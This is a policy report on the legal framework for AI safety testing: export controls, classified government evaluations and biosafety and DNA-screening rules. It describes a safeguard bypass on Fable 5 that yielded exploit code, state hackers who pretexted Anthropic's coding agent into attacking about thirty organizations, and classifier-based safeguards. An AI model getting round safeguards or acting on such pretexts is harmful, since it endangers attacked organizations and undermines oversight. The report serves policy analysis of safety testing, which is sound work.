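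But "may assist or benefit" is a broad phrase, and a violation can lead to prison. The regulation has detailed exemptions for certain semiconductor work but none for AI safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that this uncertainty could deter American researchers, although they do not cite a prosecution or a researcher who turned down such work. A cautious employer could ask BIS for an advisory opinion before the test.

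### What developers and lawyers have asked for

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that both agencies begin by issuing guidance. In it, the agencies would confirm that good-faith biosecurity tests serve the national interest, explain which licenses to use, and promise fast review with guaranteed response times. BIS would also state that such tests don't need a license under the ban on assisting weapons work.

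Bloomfield and colleagues then propose an exception to the EAR and a matching exemption from the ITAR, so that approved organizations could work with foreign specialists without a license for each case. The agencies could limit both to work with people from low-risk countries and require staff screening, security procedures, records and audits. They want the same treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, since developers usually run them at the same time.

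OpenAI had asked for something broader in a submission to the White House on October 27, 2025. In it, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". He wanted BIS and DDTC to give general authorizations for safety work on CBRN and other sensitive subjects, or to confirm that companies don't need them. Vetted staff could then work without what he called a lengthy license approval process. The request is good evidence that at least one large developer considers the rules a problem, but weaker evidence of actual delay, because Lehane gave no example and made the request in a long list of policies that would benefit OpenAI.

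As of August 13, 2026, BIS had not exempted AI testing from the ban on assisting weapons work. It last amended that regulation in January 2025, before either proposal. It is less clear whether the State Department has acted. Either agency could also have given a company guidance that is not in the published rules, so a developer planning a test should ask both.

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the same rules also give developers a reason to test. If a public model gives controlled information to a foreign user, the company that released it may have made an illegal export. The company can reduce that risk by testing what the model will reveal before releasing it. Exempting only the tests from the rules would keep this incentive, but exempting released models as well would remove it.

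### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a model itself. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says weaker models already on the market could do the same.

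At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after the executive order on voluntary government testing, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world without an individual license. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers.

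Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The letter was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

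According to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

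Mayer Brown doubts that these powers cover Lutnick's order. Anthropic's customers used the models over the internet, without receiving a copy. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. The military-intelligence provision also names particular countries, whereas the order applied to every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the government on the facts, saying that the models' reported offensive abilities give some public support to the finding of risk.

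The objection about remote access is important to outside testers because most of them also use models over the internet. If Commerce is right, a foreign tester may need a license to send even a harmless question to a controlled model, whereas the transcript rules described above apply only when the answer contains controlled information.

On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also challenged the directive in a letter to Lutnick. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, they asked for the evidence and technical evaluations behind the decision. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. On June 23, Legion, a legal software company, sued the government because its developers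 in Canada had lost access, according to SC Magazine UK.

On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter. He exempted a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, from the license requirement for Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

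On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which expressly covers deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

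These promises somewhat support the view that export controls push developers to test. But Anthropic's customers lost access to both models for more than two weeks over a weakness that, according to the company, exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

Commerce could use the same powers again. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, note that it acted without published criteria, and they doubt that the precedent will stay limited to one company or one administration. An evaluator with foreign staff should therefore know which models each of them uses and have a plan for finishing a test if some of them suddenly lose access.

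### Effects on safety staff and outside testers

The June 12 order also applied to safety researchers. Foreign nationals at Anthropic could not lawfully use Mythos 5 for two weeks or Fable 5 for 18 days. Nobody has published an account of a safety project that stopped as a result, and Anthropic's two statements do not mention one. The company built and tested the new classifier during those weeks, so some safety work continued. The order probably affected other safety work, since many technical staff at US AI companies are foreign, but the size of the effect is unknown.

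UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so the June order came too late to interrupt that work. The British government then asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. No public account describes a UK AISI test that the order stopped.

Britain had more trouble getting American models to test after the order ended. In September, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to UK AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports later that month that the institute would not get new models from OpenAI either. On October 11, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports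 in *The Telegraph* that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

If those reports are right, the White House directly obstructed a government tester, which no one has shown happened in June. The June letter cannot be the cause, because Lutnick withdrew it more than two months before Anthropic's September release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also delayed, and began testing Mythos 5 only in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The June controls account for at most 18 days of that delay.

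The best-documented harm from the order was to ordinary users and people who defend computer networks. Legion's Canadian developers could not use the models for their work. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing access to the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, security leaders said the controls put defenders at a disadvantage and called for an end to them.

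The public evidence on biological test results, the subject of the original complaint, still consists of legal analysis and one company's request. This scarcity doesn't show that delays are rare, because a company has little reason to announce that it left a foreign expert out of a test, and even less to admit that it shared a transcript without a license. The agencies could settle much of the question of how common delays are by publishing how many licenses developers have sought for safety testing and how long each took.

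### The case for keeping the controls strict

To limit the spread of biological weapons, the United States controls exports of pathogens and the know-how to produce them. A transcript in which a model gives correct, unpublished help with such a weapon is close to the core of what those controls are meant to cover, and it is no less dangerous because a safety team produced it. Nationality is a crude guide to whether someone can be trusted, but a license application at least requires the company to state who will see the material and why, and it lets the government object before a copy exists abroad.

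A loose exemption for safety testing would be easy to abuse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how state-sponsored hackers got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations in 2025 by presenting the work as defensive security testing. A person who wanted weapons information could make a similar claim to an evaluator. Bloomfield and colleagues accept the need for limits, so their proposed exemption depends on screening and audits. OpenAI, in its shorter request, mentions vetted personnel but doesn't say who would vet them.

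Broad rules also have the advantage of already existing. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that for more than 30 years the EAR have barred exports of any American technology when the exporter knows it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. These controls apply to AI systems without any new law. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* adds that Commerce can restrict dangerous information faster and with less uncertainty than Congress or the courts. The June directive showed that Commerce can act fast, but also that much can go wrong when it doesn't explain its actions.

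These are good reasons to control who reads a dangerous transcript, but they don't justify leaving American testers unsure whether their own work is a crime. BIS could say that good-faith testing does not count as support for a weapons program without giving foreign nationals access to anything new.

An ITAR exemption is a harder decision, because it would let more people read the most dangerous results. The strongest candidates for an exemption are screened specialists from Australia Group countries. The EAR already allow developers to share much controlled biological technology with them. Case-by-case approval is worth the delay for everyone else, and for any transcript that amounts to a workable weapon design.

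## Testing inside government

An export license can let a foreign specialist read a dangerous transcript, but it can't authorize anyone to see nuclear weapons secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. This status depends on the subject, whoever the author is, so lawyers call such information "born secret". A model could therefore produce Restricted Data by working out an unpublished design detail from published physics, even if its training data held no secrets. Lawful access requires a security clearance and a work-related reason, even for US citizens.

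It is uncertain how far the courts would enforce this against a private tester. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had never had access to classified documents. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material. No higher court therefore ruled on the question, and few AI developers would want to litigate it.

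Even without legal restrictions, an uncleared tester would have trouble judging a model's answers. A university physicist can check them against the open literature, but not against what weapons laboratories learned from decades of secret work. The physicist might raise an alarm over convincing nonsense, or miss a correct detail that looks unimportant. Uncleared testers also lack some knowledge about attackers. The AI Security Institute says that assessing how a model could contribute to harm often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to an attack and the groups that might use them.

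### Four routes on the public record

Governments have disclosed four arrangements for this kind of testing. All of them depend on the developer's consent.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Authority | Access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA and Anthropic | US nuclear weapons specialists | A partnership with the company | Claude models in a top secret environment | Anthropic's account of the resulting filter |
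| CAISI agreements | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Reports on some Chinese models, and general guidance |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | The NSA and other agencies | A presidential order that developers may ignore | Closed models, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | The order, but not the framework or the benchmarks |
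| UK AISI | The institute's staff and outside experts | Agreements with companies | Whatever the company agrees to provide | Methods, software and selected results |

### Nuclear tests on Claude

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment. The setting matters because a classified question typed into an ordinary chatbot would leave a copy in the developer's logs.

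After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate conversations about building nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that NNSA prepared the list at a classification level the company's staff could see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. Using artificial prompts protected both NNSA's secrets and the privacy of Anthropic's users.

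The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless nuclear conversations would still make no errors on 80 of them about one time in five. In real use, the classifier flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

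Anthropic published no figures on the nuclear weapons information Claude itself contained, so outsiders can judge the filter to some extent, but not the size of the danger it guards against.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI covers more subjects. It reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements it announced on May 5, 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part, and that they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI can therefore draw on specialists it doesn't employ. The taskforce's members come from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National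 Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, among others, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

By May 11 the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. In a June 26 letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

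Any pause was partial or short. NIST has since listed CAISI's work on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, as well as a joint project with UK AISI. It is also taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring uplift. CAISI's earlier comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with its rivals used nine public benchmarks, so anyone could repeat much of it, but the TRAINS Taskforce has not disclosed the benchmarks for its national security tests.

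CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to its NIST page, its duties include leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons. The June order assigns the classified benchmarks elsewhere.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The order directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to the Federal Register, the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The designation depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

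The White House finished designing the tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the official who announced this gave no immediate details about the measures or how the agencies would report results. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would receive the details, so researchers and US allies would not know what the tests involved.

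Some of the framework has leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it requires secure storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release, which gives testers a realistic picture of the product but leaves developers less time to fix it.

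The framework excludes open models, which a developer can't withdraw if a later test goes badly. CAISI can still assess these models after release, as it did with the Chinese ones, but by then it can only warn people about what it finds.

Even the companies have trouble consulting the rules, so a developer that wants to cooperate may struggle to find out what that involves. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), the White House didn't let companies scan or photograph the final document at the August meeting, so they are relying largely on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

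### UK AISI's national security role

Britain put national security testing in the same institute that publishes research on AI safety. Under the UK government's 2023 founding document, the institute was to test advanced models, do research and share information. It had no say over whether a company released a model, and it could not declare any system "safe". The institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025.

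In its early work, the AI Security Institute tested in stages. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they turned up something worrying, specialists spent another week or two examining it by hand. The deepest tests, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants, could take several weeks. The institute published results for four language models and publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests. It keeps its most sensitive questions private, but outsiders can still examine more of its methods than of the NSA's.

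### Acting on a secret result

If cleared specialists ask a model 200 classified questions, they can't give the developer the questions. They also can't say which answers were right, because confirming a correct answer would reveal the secret. The developer has to work with less specific feedback.

A pass or a fail is the least informative result. A developer that learns only that its model failed can postpone the release, block the whole subject or limit the model to vetted customers. Blocking the subject is crude, and in the nuclear case it would turn away engineering students along with would-be weapon makers. The developer can also change the model and resubmit it. By UK AISI's early timings, a 30-day window has room for about two ordinary rounds of testing, or perhaps a single deep one.

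A pass is useful only if the developer knows what the test covered. Before the test, the developer should ask which version of the model the government will examine, whether safeguards will be on, and which subjects the questions will cover.

General advice is more useful to developers than a grade alone. Without revealing any secrets, testers might say that the model explains one class of problem too readily, or that its refusals weaken in long conversations. Engineers can then work on the weakness using their own harmless examples, though they can't be sure the fix will also work on the secret ones. A developer can also employ a few engineers with clearances, who read the full results at a secure site and design a fix. They then have to persuade colleagues to adopt it without explaining all the reasons.

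A filter stays useful longer than a report on a single model. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet two months after NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet, so a report on the older model alone would soon have been out of date. NNSA's list of warning signs can be used for every later model. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar filters. The filter's weakness is that uncleared staff don't know what the list leaves out. Someone with a clearance should keep testing the filter, particularly as models get better at reaching the same information by other routes.

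### The case for government testers

Governments already have cleared specialists, secure buildings and legal authority to hold nuclear secrets. A private team that did the same work well without them might create new weapons secrets on an ordinary company server. Concentrating the work in government also limits how many people and machines handle the most dangerous answers. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that companies could not run evaluations tied to national security on their own.

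The case for testing inside government is very strong for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology and cybersecurity, where much of the relevant knowledge is public and private testers are already working. A secure building also protects documents better than it controls an AI agent with a network connection, and UK AISI had a test incident of its own in July.

Even justified secrecy makes testing harder. Anthropic says the hardest part of its work with NNSA was the limits on what each side could share, rather than anything technical. These secrecy rules did not prevent the test or the filter. A nuclear specialist without a clearance faces a much firmer barrier, but removing it would mean disclosing the secrets.

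### Capacity, consent and politics

CAISI averaged about two evaluations a month between its first company agreements and May 2026. That is a respectable rate for voluntary work, but the total doesn't separate deep tests from quick ones. NNSA needed a year of red-teaming before it began to develop a filter with one company. If governments insisted on doing every dangerous test themselves, many models would face delays or go untested.

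Government evaluators also can't test models that companies withhold. In September Kelly reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month. The NSA wants access to all AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, supports voluntary testing led by the NSA. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants Congress to make evaluation mandatory through an Energy Department program, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The Energy Department would bring nuclear expertise, and a mandatory program would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. It would also make the government's own errors more harmful, because developers could no longer opt out of a bad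 test.

Political control is the most troubling objection, because the evidence for it is recent and comes from several sources. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the job after four days. The deleted announcement and the reported publishing pause followed within weeks, and the June export directive against Anthropic came after that. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight. CAISI also has a reason to prefer flattering results, because NIST expects it both to test American models and to ensure US dominance of international standards. This doesn't prove that officials have altered a finding, but outsiders would have little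 chance of noticing if they did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about the June order, under which the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. The centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would be a good way to catch technical mistakes, but it would protect less against political pressure because the centers work under contract to the Defense Department.

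Publishing more about the tests would help with both problems, and much of this information could be released without revealing secrets. For each test, the agency could give the model and version, the dates and the subject, and say whether safeguards were on and whether the developer changed anything afterward. It could wait until after the model's release to publish these details, to protect commercial plans. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wants CAISI to publish what it tests for as well as which companies it tests with. That description would have to stay very general for nuclear weapons, but for most cyber and biological tests it could be specific enough for outside experts to spot a missing threat.

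## Biosafety rules for laboratory tests and DNA orders

Most tests of what an AI model knows about biology take place on a computer, where biosafety rules hardly apply. The rules become relevant when a tester grows an organism, builds a virus or orders DNA to find out whether the model's advice works. In the United States, most of these rules are conditions of federal research funding, so they do not bind a private AI company that takes no such funding and runs its own laboratory. The main exception is the law on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers especially dangerous.

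| Rule | What triggers it | How it binds | Does it cover a private AI company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | Holding, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin | By material, under federal law | Yes |
| Biosafety committee review | Work with engineered genetic material at an institution that NIH supports | By funding | Only if it takes NIH money or works at an institution that does |
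| Gain-of-function policy, July 2026 | Experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous | By funding | Only if it takes federal life sciences money, though a university partner must report such work |
| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Buying synthetic DNA or RNA, or a machine that makes them | By funding | Not without federal life sciences money, though its supplier may screen the order anyway |

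### Listed pathogens

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers agents such as Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Anyone in the United States who wants to work with a select agent must first register with the program, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. An AI company has the same duties as a university, and holding a select agent without registration can be a crime.

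These rules cover physical material, including genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but not information. Nobody has to register a transcript of a model discussing Ebola as a select agent, though sharing it with a foreign colleague may require an export license.

A list may not cover a new virus designed with an AI model. A separate criminal law bans developing or holding any biological agent as a weapon, but it allows genuine research. A company that built a dangerous new virus in good faith, with its own money, might therefore break neither law.

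### Biosafety committees

Universities usually review risky laboratory work through an institutional biosafety committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires these committees at institutions it supports, under its guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The guidelines would have covered Active Site's trial, in which beginners tried to produce a harmless engineered virus, if it had taken place at such an institution, even with an AI company paying for it. Some cities have broader requirements. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Active Site is based, has an ordinance that applies the guidelines to private laboratories.

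NIH proposed a replacement in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to unmodified organisms that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions. It would still cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money, and would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. NIH also asks how to encourage "voluntary compliance" at institutions it doesn't fund, since it can't require them to comply.

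The draft would change what laboratories report after an accident. NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules and lists what the draft would require laboratories to report: any incident at the two highest of the four biosafety levels, any suspected infection caught in a laboratory, and any escape that could put the community at risk. A private laboratory outside the system has no duty to tell NIH about any of these.

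### The gain-of-function policy of July 2026

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. It overlaps with dual-use research, which is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and write a stricter policy. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute among scientists.

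The White House approved the new policy on July 20, 2026, more than a year later. It replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal preparedness agency. The most detailed public account is *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, by the lawyer Baer (2026). The government will no longer fund work on a biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, weakening the protection that vaccines give, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

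Work that merely has the potential to produce one of these outcomes can still receive federal money if an independent government-wide body finds that it falls outside the ban. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 for a declared emergency or research critical to national security. The policy applies to any biological agent, listed or not, so it would cover a newly designed virus that the select agent rules missed. But distinguishing a substantial risk from a potential requires judgment, and a researcher who gets it wrong may lose federal funding for up to five years.

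The most important part of the policy for AI testing is an exemption for work on computers. The policy, as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), does not prohibit "purely computational" research "unless it involves an entity of concern", meaning a country, institution or person the government considers a security risk. The exemption includes using software to design new biological agents. A federally funded team can therefore ask a model to redesign a virus and have experts assess the design, but the ban or the review may apply if the team proposes to make the virus in a laboratory.

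A university can't fully avoid the policy by having an AI company pay for the experiment. Baer points out that any institution with federal life sciences funding must also look for this kind of research in its privately funded projects and report it to its main federal funder every year. An AI company's own laboratory has no such duty if it receives no federal money. The administration wants to manage the risks of private research through new legislation, which Congress would have to pass.

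Agencies had until November 17, 2026 to publish their guidance, and universities have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the July notice announcing the policy, kept NIH's earlier pauses in place until the agency's own requirements were ready. It is worth asking the funder whether its pause has ended before hiring staff for a federally funded experiment in this area.

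### Screening of DNA orders

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. The industry began screening these orders voluntarily, comparing each sequence with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

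*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that the federal government first issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and that the Biden administration later made screening a condition of research funding. The May 2025 order called for a replacement policy within 90 days, but it was not issued until November 5, 2026, 15 months late. The delay left buyers and suppliers unsure of the rules.

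The new policy is stricter than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, sets out the main terms:

- Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the laboratory) from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with a system that NIST has verified. They must also check customers and keep records for at least eight years.
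- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use.
- NIST will test screening systems and suppliers by posing as an attacker, instead of relying on companies to vouch for themselves.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

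*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s report, quotes experts who mostly welcomed the change. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, which manufacturers don't have to replace or buy back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT finds some of the key wording vague.

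The largest gap, common to most US biosafety rules, is private funding. Privately funded companies can still buy DNA from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only private customers doesn't have to screen orders. In practice, a supplier that also sells to universities may find it simpler to screen everyone, so an AI company that orders DNA for a test should expect questions about who it is and what the DNA is for. These should be easy to answer if the test uses a harmless virus.

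Congress could close the gap. In January, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to make DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The House has a similar bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and pass the result early in its next term. In June, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping, which would cover their own companies' laboratory orders.

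### The 2024 test of DNA suppliers

The best-known evidence that voluntary screening was weak comes from a safety test that itself involved hazardous material. In 2024, an MIT team that included Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, and 36 filled the order. The test did not involve an AI model, but screening is supposed to stop people from acting on dangerous advice, whether they get it from a model or a textbook.

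Industry representatives objected that the buyer had a real connection to biosecurity research, so a supplier that checked the customer could reasonably have approved the sale. They also pointed out that the fragments were legal to sell. The select agent rules cover the reconstructed virus but not isolated pieces of it.

The objection is partly fair. The headline figure would count a company as failing even if it recognized the sequence, checked the buyer and then shipped the order, as its screening was meant to allow. The result therefore can't show that 36 suppliers would have sold to a terrorist, but it does show that suppliers rarely stopped an order for parts of a notorious pandemic virus. Esvelt also had an interest in the subject, having helped found SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers free screening software, but the number of filled orders doesn't depend on his opinion.

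Screening specialists now treat such tests as a normal measure of performance. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic red-teaming by 2030. They also want attackers to be unsure which suppliers might let an order through, so they wouldn't welcome a public ranking.

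The FBI's part in the 2024 test is a useful precedent for anyone planning a similar test. Official approval protects testers from being investigated as suspects and gives an agency the chance to object before any DNA ships. NIST's new testing role may make private tests less necessary, at least for suppliers that seek certification.

### Restricting pathogen data by tiers

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help design vaccines, and might help design dangerous viruses. In 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University proposed controls on the data that would teach a model to design such viruses. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the plan, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*.

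Under the proposal, the controls on a dataset would depend on how much it adds to the risk of misuse. Most biological data would stay open to everyone. The strictest controls would cover a narrow band of data, such as those linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads or how well it evades immunity. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote the proposal, says legitimate researchers should still get this data, but not through anonymous downloads. Medical records are the nearest comparison, since scientists can study them under certain conditions.

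Some developers already leave virus data out of training to limit the model's knowledge of viruses. But if the data are on the internet, anyone who downloads the model can train it further on those data. The proposal responds to this weakness.

The plan also matters to testers, because finding out whether the precaution works requires them to do what an attacker would do. They have to train the model on the missing data and measure what it learns. If those data were in a restricted tier, testers would have to show a legitimate purpose and might have to work on an approved computer system. A university group could probably manage that, but an independent researcher without an institution might not, and a short test could end before the approval arrived. The proposal would work better for testing if approved evaluators could get standing access that covers a series of models.

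Restricting data could also improve some tests. A model can't have memorized the answers to questions drawn from data its developer never saw, so a restricted dataset would make a good private test.

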